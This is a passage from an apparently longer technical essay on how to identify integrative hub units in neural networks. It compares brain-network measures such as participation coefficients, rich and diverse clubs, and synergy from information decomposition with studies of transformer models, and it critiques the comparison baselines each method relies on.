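Power, Schlaggar and colleagues (2013) made this objection in *Evidence for hubs in human functional brain networks*. Earlier studies had ranked brain regions by degree and found hubs in the default mode network, a group of regions especially active when people are at rest. Power and colleagues argued that these regions might have high degree simply because they belong to a large module. They looked instead for regions that take part in several modules, and for places where several modules lie close together. The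 second method has no counterpart in a standard transformer, whose units have no positions in space.

The choice of measure affects which brain regions are identified as hubs. Yuan and colleagues report that degree consistently picks out the posterior cingulate cortex and precuneus, the medial prefrontal cortex and the inferior parietal gyrus. P mainly picks out other regions, including the anterior insula and the middle frontal gyrus.

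P depends on module size, though less than degree does. Suppose three modules have 100, 10 and 10 members, and a unit has edges to half the members of each. It has 50, 5 and 5 edges, so P = 0.29, which would make it provincial. If P is calculated from the share of each module the unit connects to instead of the number of edges, the three values are equal and P = 0.67. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) describes a related bias, in which P depends on how densely connected the unit's own module is, and cites a normalised version that reduces it.

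There is also the question of what P would be by chance. If a unit's k edges fall at random over M modules of equal size, its expected score is

P = (1 − 1/k) × (1 − 1/M)

With 50 edges and 10 modules, this is 0.98 × 0.9 ≈ 0.88. We would expect a score of 0.88 even if a unit's edges had nothing to do with the modules, so the score alone is not strong evidence that the unit links them. Noise therefore tends to raise P. Randomising the graph while keeping every unit's degree and module shows which scores are higher than chance, and which units' edges are spread unusually evenly across modules even though the units belong to a clear module.

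### What high participation means in the brain

The 2015 study by Bertolero, Yeo and D'Esposito found that activity at connector nodes rose with the number of functions a task engaged, which is some of the best evidence for interpreting a high P as a sign of integration. They identified the modules and connector nodes in scans of people at rest, then looked at activity in a separate database of task experiments, so the task data didn't affect which nodes counted as connectors. The graph had 14 modules and roughly 25 connector hubs, according to Neuroscience News' *‘Connector Hubs’ Help Brain Network Coordination*, which calls the modules networks.

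A statistical model described each task as a mixture of cognitive functions. The brain areas for these functions matched the modules well, which suggests that each module has a distinct function. Activity in a module's local nodes apparently didn't increase when other modules were also engaged.

The result has at least three explanations besides integration and coordination. Tasks that engage more functions may be harder, so the connectors could be responding to effort or attention. The model also estimated the functions from the same database of brain activity, so the number of functions isn't fully independent of the activity the researchers compared it with. Finally, a region that receives signals from three modules may be more active when all three are active, even if it only adds their signals together. A neuron in a language model with positive weights from three modules would show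 the same pattern. To rule this out, we would need to know whether its output depends on the combination of signals in a way that adding them doesn't explain.

In their 2018 study, Bertolero and colleagues compared people instead of tasks. For each of 264 regions, they correlated the region's P with the modularity of the person's whole network and with task performance. Both correlations tended to be higher for regions that were connectors on average. The link with modularity is notable because a more modular network has more edges inside modules, which would normally lower P. But they found a similar pattern for local hubs and their strength within modules, so diverse connections were not the only kind associated with better performance.

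Studies of brain damage give mixed support. Yuan and colleagues cite Gratton and colleagues' finding that damage to regions with a high P was related to the modularity of patients' brain networks, while damage to regions with a high within-module degree was not. Yuan and colleagues then used a method that considers the whole pattern of damage at once to study 96 patients. Its predictions of three properties of the patients' networks correlated only weakly with the actual values (0.22 to 0.27).

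Damage to 19 regions contributed significantly to these predictions. In healthy people, only 5 of the 19 had a P above 0.3, while 13 had an above-average within-module degree but a low P. Some well-known hubs, including the posterior cingulate cortex, weren't among the 19. Damage to connectors made some networks more integrated and others more segregated. A high P is therefore a reason to study a brain region further, but it doesn't predict what will happen if the region is damaged.

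### Hubs by degree in large models

Most hub studies of large models use degree or strength. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin built co-activation graphs for two Gemma 3 models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The nodes are transcoder features, 16,384 per layer, and the edges come from the features' activity on a million tokens of educational web text. They report "scale-free hubs", meaning that most features have few edges and a few have very many, with no typical number in between. They also found communities with the Leiden algorithm and report that the hubs and communities are interpretable.

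"Scale-free" describes the degree distribution, and the paper's abstract doesn't mention a participation coefficient or any other cross-module score. The objection about module size applies to graphs like these. How often a feature is active matters too, because a feature active on a tenth of all tokens has many more chances to occur with others than one active on a thousandth. Deng and Jin report that the graphs resemble the cortex in four respects, with similar values, but a similar degree distribution doesn't show that the hubs have similar functions. Calculating P for the same features would be useful, since the communities are already available.

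*Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* studies models that answer questions about images. It defines a hub as a coordinate in the top 1% of its layer by strength, using absolute correlations. Hubs in the full graph recurred across images and questions more often than hubs from image tokens alone or text tokens alone, and were most stable in the middle layers. The study doesn't divide the coordinates into modules, so it has no cross-module measure.

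These hubs may not join vision and language, even though they come from graphs that include both image and text tokens, because mixing the tokens can create edges by itself. Suppose two coordinates vary independently within each kind of token, with a standard deviation of 1, but both average 2 higher on image tokens. They would correlate at 0.5 over an equal mix of image and text tokens. Any two coordinates that distinguish images from text would correlate in this way, whatever the image shows. This would also explain why the hubs are more stable in the full graph than in the graphs for one kind of token.

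Zeroing the hubs lowered accuracy more than zeroing the most active coordinates or random ones. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the effect was largest in layer 0, before the model can have combined much of the image and text. Scaling a single hub in InternVL3-1B up or down also made its answers worse. These results are good evidence that the models depend on the hubs, but not that the hubs integrate information.

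Another approach is to look for hubs in the weights of attention heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) measures how much the directions used by two heads overlap and proposes hub scores for heads in models with fewer than a billion parameters. These scores measure similarity between heads rather than how widely edges spread across functional modules, and according to the paper, the overlap doesn't identify what a head does.

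*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that degree reflects integration. It groups the components of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B into parcels, similar to regions on a brain map, and relates them to capabilities ranging from basic to complex. Parcels for complex capabilities covered a broader range of meanings, which the paper takes as a sign that they combine several operations, but parcels for basic capabilities had higher degrees. In these models, the best-connected parcels seem to be the ones that many other capabilities reuse.

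### Experts used in nearly every domain

It is simple to look for units that serve many functions in a mixture-of-experts model, because its router assigns each expert a weight. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied three such models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. They sorted the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, into nine domains such as mathematics, biology and medicine, and business and law. For each layer and domain, they ranked the experts by average routing weight.

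Wang and colleagues considered an expert a candidate for their "standing committee" if it was among the top experts in more than 80% of the domains, or at least eight of the nine. They counted as many top experts as the router selects per token, which is six or eight depending on the model. From the candidates, they chose those with the best combinations of high average rank and little variation between domains.

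The domains shared most of their top experts. In OLMoE, which selects 8 of 64 experts, the average overlap between two domains was 0.87, measured the same way as Han and colleagues' overlap between tasks. This means two domains shared about 7.4 of their 8 top experts, while two random sets would share one on average. The other two models also averaged 0.87, although one pair of domains in Qwen3-30B-A3B had an overlap of 0.53. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two experts that are always active by design, but its ordinary experts still overlapped just as much.

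This measures use across domains and doesn't involve degree or edges between modules. Like P, it rewards an even spread, but an expert, like Han and colleagues' shared neurons, can serve several domains without connecting them. Wang and colleagues' examination of the experts suggests that committee members handle the structure of reasoning and syntax, while other experts handle knowledge of particular domains. All nine domains need syntax, so a syntax expert would be on the committee even if it never combined mathematics with law.

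The test format may also increase the overlap. Wang and colleagues generally recorded the routing at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice test, questions from different domains often end similarly, and the model always has to choose an answer next. Recording the routing at every token, on texts with different formats, would show how much of the committee remains. Averages can also hide specialisation, because an expert that matters greatly for a few tokens about chemistry may have a low average weight even in chemistry.

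### Participation coefficients in Llama

Bhandari and colleagues appear to be the only researchers to have published participation coefficients for large language models. They calculated the coefficients for their graphs of weight matrices in Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, a model derived from Llama, each with about 7 billion parameters. Most matrices had a P between 0.6 and 1.0, and the researchers interpret a high P as a sign that a matrix acts as "an integrative or intermediary component".

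The edges in this graph don't support that interpretation. The weight of each edge is calculated by multiplying two matrices' importance for each skill, then adding the products across all skills. None of the products is negative, so nearly every pair of matrices is connected until the researchers thin out the graph. A matrix that matters a little for every skill will have edges to every module, even if no signal passes between it and the other matrices. The graph could therefore identify general-purpose matrices, but not matrices that carry information between modules.

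We would also expect high scores by chance in a dense graph with many modules. Bhandari and colleagues don't report P for a randomised version of the graph, so we can't tell whether 0.6 to 1.0 is high or low for these models. The scores changed with the method for deciding which weights were essential. Removing weights in blocks gave a wider range of roles, while removing them by channel gave almost uniformly high values of P.

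Their z-score formula uses each matrix's total degree instead of the usual degree inside the module. In the twelve-head graph, this would give A1 a z of 1.73, the maximum for a module of four, purely because of its edges to other modules. A high z by this formula is therefore not evidence that a matrix is a hub within its own module.

### Hub scores that change with the task

All these studies give a unit one score for a whole set of texts, or one for each text. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, show that an average over tasks can hide changes in a component's role from one task to another. They gave five models statements about which links existed between three points, A, B and C. In one task, the models had to say whether a path led from A through B to C, and in the other, whether A had a direct link to C. Only the instruction differed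 between the tasks; the statements were the same.

The researchers shifted the output of an early attention head in both directions and measured the response in two later heads and in the residual stream. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the early head's influence changed as follows:

| Influence of the early head on | Path task | Direct-link task |
|---|---|---|
| Second head | −0.0145 | 0.0010 |
| Third head | 0.0107 | 0.0238 |
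| Later residual stream | 0.0446 | 0.0346 |

Mohapatra and Bassett didn't calculate hub scores, but we can calculate them from these numbers. Using absolute values, the head's outgoing strength is 0.070 in the path task and 0.059 in the direct-link task. If we treat each of the three targets as its own module, the head's P is 0.53 in the path task and 0.50 in the direct-link task. Both scores differ little between the tasks, even though the head's influence on the second head almost disappeared and its influence on the third more than doubled.

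In another experiment, the researchers changed the internal activity of two models so that the models read a different statement from the one in the instruction. For each prompt, they estimated how a later head responds to an earlier one, with and without this change, and then predicted the later head's response to a new intervention. In Gemma-2-9B, the estimate for the matching condition had a 54% smaller error than the average of the two estimates. In Qwen3-14B, the error was only 5% smaller. How much accuracy an average graph loses therefore depends on the model. An analyst can check for this loss by scoring the same units separately for each task and comparing which modules their strongest edges reach.

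## Testing for a rich club

The scores so far measure units one at a time, but hubs may also work as a group. If a network's main hubs link mostly to each other, they could exchange signals from many modules, and studying one hub alone might tell us little. Network scientists call such a group a rich club. To test for one, we check whether high-degree nodes share more edges with each other than we would expect from their degrees alone.

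### The rich-club coefficient

Choose a degree k and keep only the nodes with more than k edges. The rich-club coefficient is the share of possible edges that exist among the nodes that remain:

φ(k) = 2E/[N(N − 1)]

N is the number of remaining nodes and E is the number of edges between them. In the twelve-head graph, all heads remain at k = 2, so φ = 21/66 ≈ 0.32. At k = 3, only A1, B1 and C1 remain, and all three possible edges between them exist, so φ = 1.

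This proves nothing by itself, because nodes with many edges are more likely to share one by chance. Suppose we rewire the graph at random while each head keeps its degree. The chance of an edge between two heads is roughly the product of their degrees divided by twice the number of edges. For two heads of degree 5, this is 25/42 ≈ 0.60. The normalised coefficient divides the real value by the random one:

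φ_norm = φ/φ_rand = 1/0.60 ≈ 1.7

A value above 1 means that the hubs are more densely linked than their degrees predict. But three hubs are too few to claim significance. If the three edges were independent, all three would appear in 0.6³ ≈ 0.22 of the rewired graphs, so about one random graph in five would link the hubs as densely as the real graph does.

*Rich-clubness test* (Muscoloni and Cannistraci, 2017) describes the usual way to rewire a graph. The analyst picks two edges at random, swaps one endpoint of each unless this would duplicate an existing edge, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of rewired graphs, often out of 1,000, whose rich-club coefficient is at least as high as the real graph's. Researchers normally calculate a p-value for every k. In a network of yeast proteins, this gave significant results only at the lowest degrees, where the "club" would include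 many poorly connected proteins.

Rewiring also fails when hubs have so many edges that they remain fully linked afterwards. In a map of the internet that Muscoloni and Cannistraci analysed, φ was very high in both the real and the rewired networks for the upper half of the degree range, so the ratio couldn't reveal a club. They instead broke edges between hubs more often than other edges when rewiring, and found a significant rich club (p < 0.001). However, a comparison network designed to have few edges between hubs makes a club easier to find and no longer shows what the degrees alone would produce.

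Some researchers put less weight on comparison networks. Zamora-López and colleagues found that rewired versions of the four nervous systems they studied had nearly the same coefficients as the real ones, so they identified each club by its density, with a threshold of 0.8. *Structure and dynamics of core-periphery networks* (2013) describes a similar argument by Mondragón and Zhou that the raw coefficient can be informative without a comparison network. Using the raw coefficient is reasonable if we only want to know how signals could spread, since densely linked hubs have the same effect whatever the reason for the links. But we need a comparison network to claim that training organised the hubs into a club.

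Even a genuine club may hold few of a network's edges. *How Rich is the Rich-Club?* (Ramirez, Barjuan and Serrano, 2026) also divides the average number of edges a club member has to other members by the average number of edges per node in the whole graph. A1, B1 and C1 each have two edges inside the club, while the average head has 3.5 edges, so the ratio is 0.57. In real networks with a rich club, Ramirez and colleagues removed all edges among the 10% of nodes with the highest degree and calculated how much more contagious an infection would have to be to spread. The median increase was about 78% in networks where the ratio was above 1 and 16% in the others.

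A network can also have integrative hubs without a rich club. Muscoloni and Cannistraci found no significant club in the yeast network as a whole (p = 0.357). *The rich-club phenomenon across complex network hierarchies* repeats a possible explanation, that each highly connected protein coordinates its own functional modules and needs few links to other hubs.

### Weighted rich clubs

In a weighted graph, hubs can favour each other in two ways: by sharing more edges or by sharing stronger ones. Alstott, Panzarasa and colleagues (2014), in *A Unifying Framework for Measuring Weighted Rich Clubs*, show that many competing formulas reduce to the same ratio when the comparison network is suitable:

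φ_norm = C/C_rand

C is the total weight of the edges between the hubs. The result depends on what the analyst randomises. Suppose the three edges between A1, B1 and C1 have a weight of 0.7 and all other edges have a weight of 1, so C = 2.1:

| What the analyst randomises | Real value | Expected value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges, ignoring weights | 3 edges | 1.79 edges | 1.7 |
| Weights, keeping the edges in place | 2.1 | 2.87 | 0.73 |
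| Both edges and weights | 2.1 | 1.71 | 1.2 |

The hubs share more edges than expected, but those edges are weak. Randomising edges and weights together hides this weakness. Alstott and colleagues found the same pattern in a map of fibres in the human cortex. Hub regions had unusually many connections with each other, but those connections had fewer fibres than expected, and the combined test still showed a rich club. In the global airline network, hubs shared both more routes and more flights per route than expected. *Prominence and control* (2008) had proposed shuffling either the weights alone or the weights and edges together.

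*Rich-club vs rich-multipolarization phenomena in weighted networks* (Serrano, 2008) compared networks with versions in which nodes keep their strengths but edges can change. US airports had a mild rich club by degree, but the busiest airports by passenger numbers shared less traffic than expected. The largest trading nations also traded less with one another than expected on average, but trade was strong within two blocks, one made up of the United States, Japan and China, and the other of Britain, France and Germany. Hubs in a neural network could likewise form several small clubs, so it is worth checking each pair of hubs as well as the average.

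The weighted test matters for transformers because nearly every pair of neurons in different layers has some virtual weight. Without a threshold, the unweighted coefficient would be about as high as the layers allow at every k, and almost no edges could be rewired. *On the rich-club effect in dense and weighted networks* (Zlatic, Bianconi and colleagues, 2008) addresses this problem by treating a dense graph as a weighted one. Rewiring can then place several edges between the same two nodes, and it preserves strength instead of degree. *Dense and sparse vertex connectivity in networks* (2020) reports no consensus on either the weighted coefficient or its comparison network, so a weighted result means little unless the researchers state what they randomised.

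### The human rich club

The best-known rich club is in the human brain. In *Rich-Club Organization of the Human Connectome*, van den Heuvel and Sporns (2011) used diffusion MRI to trace fibres between 82 brain regions in 21 people. They kept the connections present in at least 75% of the people and compared the resulting graph with 1,000 rewired versions. The normalised rich-club coefficient was above 1 and rose with degree from k = 11 to k = 17 (p = 0.028).

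The club at k = 17 has 12 regions, six in each hemisphere: the precuneus, the superior frontal and superior parietal cortex, the hippocampus, the putamen and the thalamus. Tests on weighted graphs gave lower p-values, but Alstott and colleagues point out that these tests mixed the effects of edges and weights. *Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex* (Harriger, van den Heuvel and Sporns, 2012) also reports a rich club in tracer data, so the finding doesn't depend only on diffusion MRI.

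Of the shortest paths between regions outside the human club, 89% ran through at least one of its members. For random sets of 12 regions, the average was 32%. This comparison exaggerates the club's importance, because any 12 high-degree regions would lie on more paths than 12 random ones, whether or not they were linked to each other.

A second analysis has a better control. Removing all connections among the club's members lowered the graph's global efficiency, a score that falls as paths get longer, by 18%. Removing the same total weight from the members' other connections lowered it by about 5% at most. The connections within the club therefore matter more to the graph's efficiency than its members' other connections. But this result is calculated from a map of fibres and assumes that signals take short paths.

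The club's cortical regions were connector hubs, but the thalamus and putamen, also members, were provincial hubs, so membership doesn't tell us whether a region links modules. Membership isn't fixed either. *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks* (2016) found five peaks in the normalised coefficient, which suggests several clubs of different sizes. When the paper's search for modules allowed for wiring cost, club regions were more likely to share a module, so a region could stop being a connector without any change in its connections.

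### The diverse club

Bertolero, Yeo and D'Esposito (2017), in *The diverse club*, argue that researchers looking for integration have focused on the wrong set of nodes, the rich club. They compared the rich club, defined as the top 20% of nodes by strength, with a "diverse club" of the top 20% by participation coefficient. Their networks included the nervous system of *C. elegans*, the macaque cortex, correlated activity in the human brain, the US power grid and global air traffic. The human data came from 471 people at rest and during six tasks. The human brain was divided into 264 regions, with 53 in each club. No more than 23% of the human regions were in both clubs.

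The researchers compared the number of edges inside each club with the average for 1,000 random graphs in which every node kept its original number of edges. The diverse club was typically at least as densely linked as the rich club, and up to four times as densely linked in the human brain. In every network, removing 50% to 90% of the edges inside the diverse club lengthened the shortest paths more than removing the same share inside the rich club.

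As in the 2015 study, activity in the human diverse club rose with the number of modules that a task engaged (r = 0.45), but activity in the rich club fell (r = −0.37). The fall is evidence that a rich club based on correlations is not an integrator, but we can infer little from it about the rich club that van den Heuvel and Sporns found in the fibres. Bertolero and colleagues acknowledge that strength can be artificially high in correlation graphs, and a large module is one possible cause. More of their rich-club regions were in the default mode network than in any other system. That network is especially active at rest, so we would expect its activity to fall during demanding tasks.

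Bertolero and colleagues also simulated how a diverse club might evolve. They started with 100 nodes and 247 random edges, and repeatedly moved edges to increase modularity and shorten paths. When they weighted modularity three times as heavily as short paths, a densely linked diverse club emerged, but a rich club did not. Moving edges at random produced neither. This trade-off is a plausible explanation for diverse clubs in brains, where distant modules need connections, but it is less convincing for transformers, whose neurons can already reach any later layer in one step through the residual stream.

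In the twelve-head graph, the two clubs are the same, because A1, B1 and C1 have the highest degree and are the only heads with a participation coefficient above zero. Suppose we rewire the graph again, this time also preserving each head's number of edges to each module. A1's edge to module B must then lead to B1, because no other head in B has an edge to A. The same reasoning fixes the other two edges between modules, and the edges inside each module can't change because every possible one already exists. The rewired graph is therefore identical to the original, and the normalised coefficient falls from 1.7 to 1. Here the club reflects only the fact that three heads have all the edges between modules. An analyst who has already calculated participation coefficients should use this stricter comparison to check whether a club adds any information.

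### Comparison networks for trained models

Degree-preserving rewiring suits a thresholded weight graph or causal graph, as long as it respects the layers. For example, if one edge runs from layer 2 to layer 5 and another from layer 5 to layer 9, exchanging their targets would create an edge within layer 5, which a transformer can't have. Exchanging targets only between edges that join the same two layers is safer. The rich-club coefficient should also count only pairs of units in different layers as possible edges, because otherwise a set of hubs in one layer would always score zero.

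Rewiring does not preserve another constraint on weight graphs, which is that the virtual weights between two large layers are a product of two narrower matrices, as in the Dragon Hatchling. Products of random matrices are therefore again a useful baseline. For sparse transformers like those of Zhang and colleagues, the random matrices should have the same fraction of zeros as the trained ones.

The random matrices should also match the trained ones in the length of each unit's weight vectors, because length alone can create a rich club. Suppose a few neurons have input and output weight vectors of length 3 in a stream of 768 dimensions, and all others have vectors of length 1. If the directions are random and we keep virtual weights above 0.1 in absolute value, the large neurons form a dense group, with about 76% of the possible edges among them, compared with only 0.6% among the ordinary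 neurons. If the product of the random matrices has the same club as the trained model, the club reflects the lengths of the weight vectors rather than their directions.

For co-activation graphs, rewiring is a poor comparison, because it can produce sets of correlations that no data could have. If units a and b correlate at 0.8, and b and c also correlate at 0.8, the correlation between a and c must be at least

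0.8 × 0.8 − √[(1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)] = 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28

If two hubs each correlate at 0.9 with the same unit, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62, so they will always share an edge when the threshold is 0.5. Rewiring can remove that edge, so the random graphs contain fewer triangles than real correlations require. The same problem may have inflated both clubs in the human data of Bertolero and colleagues.

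The analyst can avoid this by shuffling each unit's recorded activations independently and then recalculating the correlations. Each unit keeps the same activation values but loses its relation to the others. This is a good check for rare features that might coincide by chance, but almost any trained model would pass it, because units that respond to the same topic correlate. Shuffling only among tokens from texts on the same topic preserves these shared preferences and tests whether the club goes beyond them. Because neighbouring tokens resemble each other, it also helps to shuffle whole stretches of text rather than single tokens.

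A stricter alternative is to generate random signals whose correlations have the same average and spread as the real ones. Because these correlations come from actual signals, they can all occur together, and they necessarily produce about as much clustering as the real correlations do. Comparing the real network with these random ones tests whether its hubs are more closely linked than the general level of correlation would explain.

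Comparing the trained network with an untrained one tests whether training produced the rich club. The untrained network has the same architecture and reads the same text, so the comparison controls for correlations that come directly from the input. It is also useful for measuring synergy. The comparison needs more than one untrained network because the starting weights can matter a great deal. *Structure and Performance of Fully Connected Neural Networks* (2021) used 4,000 image classifiers with different starting weights for this reason.

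A rich club may not help the network perform its task, even if it appears only after training. *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) derives equations for how weights grow in fully connected networks and predicts that strong connections will form channels from input to output. In an example run on artificial data, channels appeared within the first five of 250 training passes. Such channels could register as a weighted rich club because they connect strong nodes to each other. Training a second network on randomly shuffled labels, or a language model on shuffled text, would help separate the effects of the task from those of training in general.

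| Comparison | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Degree-preserving rewiring within pairs of layers | Each unit's number of edges between those layers | Do hubs share more edges than their degrees predict? |
| Rewiring that also keeps edges per module | Degree and participation coefficient | Does the club add anything to the connector scores? |
| Shuffled weights on fixed edges | Which units have an edge | Are the edges between hubs unusually strong? |
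| Random low-rank products | Compressed form and the size of each unit's weights | Does the club depend on the directions of the trained weights? |
| Shuffled activations | How often and how strongly each unit is active | Are the correlations more than chance? |
| Random signals with matched correlations | General level and spread of correlation | Are hubs more closely linked than correlated data require? |
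| Untrained networks | Architecture and input text | Did training produce the club? |

### Tests on artificial networks

*Cortical Circuits from Scratch* (2017) appears to contain the only published rich-club test on an artificial neural network. The network is a simulated circuit that organises its own connections by rules based on biology, and it was not trained on a task as a language model is. Some neurons developed very many connections, and these neurons were more densely linked to each other than in 100 rewired networks with the same degrees. Rewiring is a suitable comparison here because each edge is a simulated synapse that can be present or absent. The result shows that such rules can produce a rich club, but it does not show that gradient descent does.

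No one appears to have published a rich-club test on a network trained for a task, including any large language model, though one may exist. Several studies come close. Deng and Jin compare their graphs of Gemma features with the cortex on four properties: short paths combined with tight local clusters, modules, scale-free hubs, and a difference between structural and functional organisation. The four don't include a rich club, and we can't infer one from the hubs, because Zamora-López and colleagues show that a standard model with a similar degree distribution has no rich club.

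Zheng and colleagues identified the 50 coordinates with the highest average degree in a language model's correlation graphs. Nearly 40 of them were among the hubs for every text, but this doesn't show that they are densely linked to each other. The correlation matrices already contain all the edges needed to test this. However, a club among these coordinates might disappear after a rotation of the residual stream, so Deng and Jin's features would be a better place to start testing for both rich and diverse clubs.

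## Measuring whether a unit combines information

Degree, participation coefficients and rich-club tests are all computed from a graph's edges. Edges can show that a unit is connected to two modules, but not that it combines their information. In a co-activation graph, a unit that combines two signals perfectly may have no edges.

Suppose two units each output 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. A third unit takes these as inputs and outputs their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Given either input alone, the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the two inputs together determine it, so they provide 1 bit of information about it. All of this information is synergy, because neither input provides any of it alone. But no two of the three units are correlated, so a co-activation graph would have no edges among them, and a ranking by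 degree would put the third unit last.

Similarly, in the card network, whether a card belongs to the set depends on colour and shape together. The unit that compares the two is the best integrative hub in that network, yet its activity doesn't correlate with that of either module. A weight graph would show its edges to both modules, but a unit that only adds the two signals would have the same edges.

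### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. Partial information decomposition (PID) splits the information that two sources give about a target. Redundant information (R) is available from either source alone, unique information (U) from only one of them, and synergistic information (S) only from both together:

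I(both) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(first) = R + U₁

I(second) = R + U₂

The card network provides a pure case of each:

| Sources | Target | Information from each source | Information from both | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units that both report the colour | Colour | 1 bit, 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| A colour unit and a shape unit | Colour | 1 bit, 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique |
| A colour unit and a shape unit | Whether the card is in the set | 0 bits, 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergistic |

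Mixed cases are harder because there are three equations and four unknowns, so researchers need a separate definition for one of the parts, usually the redundancy. Riedl and Rosas (2026) explain in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that no definition is best for every purpose, since some of the properties researchers want are incompatible. A common choice, minimum mutual information, sets the redundancy to the smaller of the amounts of information the two sources each carry about the target. An older definition, I_min, takes the smaller amount separately for each possible value of the target, then averages over the values.

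The choice of redundancy measure can change the synergy a lot. Suppose a target is red, green or blue with equal probability. One unit shows only whether it is red, and another only whether it is blue. Each gives 0.92 bits about the colour, and together they give 1.58 bits. Minimum mutual information gives a redundancy of 0.92 bits and a synergy of 0.67 bits, while I_min gives a redundancy of 0.58 bits and a synergy of 0.33 bits.

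Synergy also doesn't prove that a unit does more than add. If a unit outputs the sum of two fair bits, each bit gives 0.5 bits about the sum and both together give 1.5. Either definition puts the redundancy at 0.5 bits, which leaves 1 bit of synergy, as much as for the exclusive-or. A simple check tells the two apart. If f(a, b) is the unit's output for bits a and b, calculate

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

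For the sum, this is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and for the exclusive-or it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. An analyst could run the same calculation on a candidate hub's activity, using four kinds of prompt: those that engage both modules, only the first, only the second, or neither. A result of zero would mean that the unit's activity is just the sum of two separate effects.

In a hub search, the natural sources are the activities of two modules, and the target is the activity of the candidate unit. In the card network, a unit that passes on only the colour has unique information, while the unit that compares colour with shape has 1 bit of synergistic information. A later unit that copies the answer would also score 1 bit, so the analyst still has to find where the synergy first appears.

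### Synergy over time

Brain researchers often apply these ideas to recordings, by measuring how well the current activity of two regions predicts their activity a moment later. The method for this is integrated information decomposition, or ΦID. It starts from the information that two units' current states give about their joint next state:

I(X₁(t), X₂(t); X₁(t+1), X₂(t+1))

At each of the two moments, the information can be redundant, unique to one unit, unique to the other, or synergistic. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts.

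If two units are both active whenever the text is in French, they carry information that is redundant at both moments, because either one shows the language now and predicts that both will still be active at the next step. Suppose instead that two units each switch on and off at random, but always match in some texts and always differ in others. Neither unit's current state predicts anything on its own, but the two states together show whether the units match, which stays the same throughout a text. This information is synergistic at both moments.

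A different one of the 16 parts covers the case where a unit combines two signals. For example, if the first unit's next state is the exclusive-or of both units' current states, information that was synergistic becomes unique to the first unit. This part is the closest of the 16 to our second condition for an integrative hub, but the main study of synergy in language models doesn't use it.

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

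*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) applied ΦID to Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, using attention heads as nodes, and to DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, using experts as nodes. The models answered 60 prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue that shows empathy. For each 100-token response, the researchers recorded the length of every head's or expert's output vector at each token, which gave each unit a time series with one value per token.

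For every pair of units, the researchers measured the information that was synergistic at both moments and the information that was redundant at both. They averaged these values over time and prompts, then over all of a unit's partners. They then ranked the units by synergy and by redundancy and subtracted the second rank from the first. In a model with 144 heads, for example, a head that ranks 120th from the bottom for synergy and 30th from the bottom for redundancy scores 90. These differences always add up to zero across a model, so every model has some units with high scores, and the interesting result is where those units are.

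In all the models, the highest scores were in the middle layers and the lowest in the early and late layers. The researchers call the middle layers a synergistic core and the rest a redundant periphery. They also examined Pythia-1B, whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. The earliest snapshots had no clear pattern across layers, and the core emerged gradually before stabilising, so the transformer design alone doesn't produce it. But much else changes during training, so this doesn't show that the core makes the model capable.

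Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then built two graphs for each model, one with synergy as the edge weights and one with redundancy. The synergy graph always had higher global efficiency, and the redundancy graph always had higher modularity. Luppi and colleagues had earlier found the same contrast in the human brain. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues interpret the high efficiency as a sign that the core integrates information well through communication between its nodes. This is hard to justify, because an edge in the synergy graph means that two heads jointly predict their next states, and no signal travels along it. The modularity result is easier to accept, since groups of heads that respond to the same thing would be redundant with each other.

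### Damaging and training the core

To test whether the model depends on the core, the researchers also switched off heads or experts in four models, from most to least synergistic, and measured how far the next-token predictions moved from the original ones. The intact and damaged models both processed the same text, generated by the intact model, so that an early difference couldn't build up over the response. Removing the most synergistic units first changed the predictions more than removing units in random order.

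In another experiment, adding random noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, more than adding noise to random heads did. Accuracy fell least when the noise was added to the most redundant heads.

Finally, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further while updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half or a random half. With supervised training, in which the model learns from worked solutions, the choice of half made no significant difference. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers, updating the synergistic half gave the best results. Over five runs per condition, it beat the random half by about 1.4 standard deviations and the redundant half by about 5.0. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation, which depends on synergy,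 while supervised training promotes memorisation, which could happen anywhere in the network.

These results are stronger evidence than a map of the core alone, because they come from changing the model. But the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the redundant heads are mostly in the early and late layers and the random heads come from all layers. The results could therefore reflect the importance of the middle layers rather than of synergy. Comparing high- and low-synergy heads within the same layers, in both the damage and training experiments, would help separate these explanations.

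The experiments also don't test the third condition for an integrative hub, which is that disrupting it harms tasks that combine skills more than tasks that use those skills separately. The noise test used only MATH, whose problems usually combine several skills. If the noise also severely impaired performance on one-step arithmetic and simple reading, the synergistic heads would be generally important rather than specifically integrative.

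### The case for synergy

Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers should use PID to judge any claim that an AI system is more than the sum of its parts. They point out that "integration" can mean that all parts carry the same signal or that different parts contribute different pieces. Correlations detect the shared signal, while PID distinguishes the two kinds of integration. PID also makes a vague claim falsifiable, because the claim fails if a group of units carries no synergistic information about an outcome.

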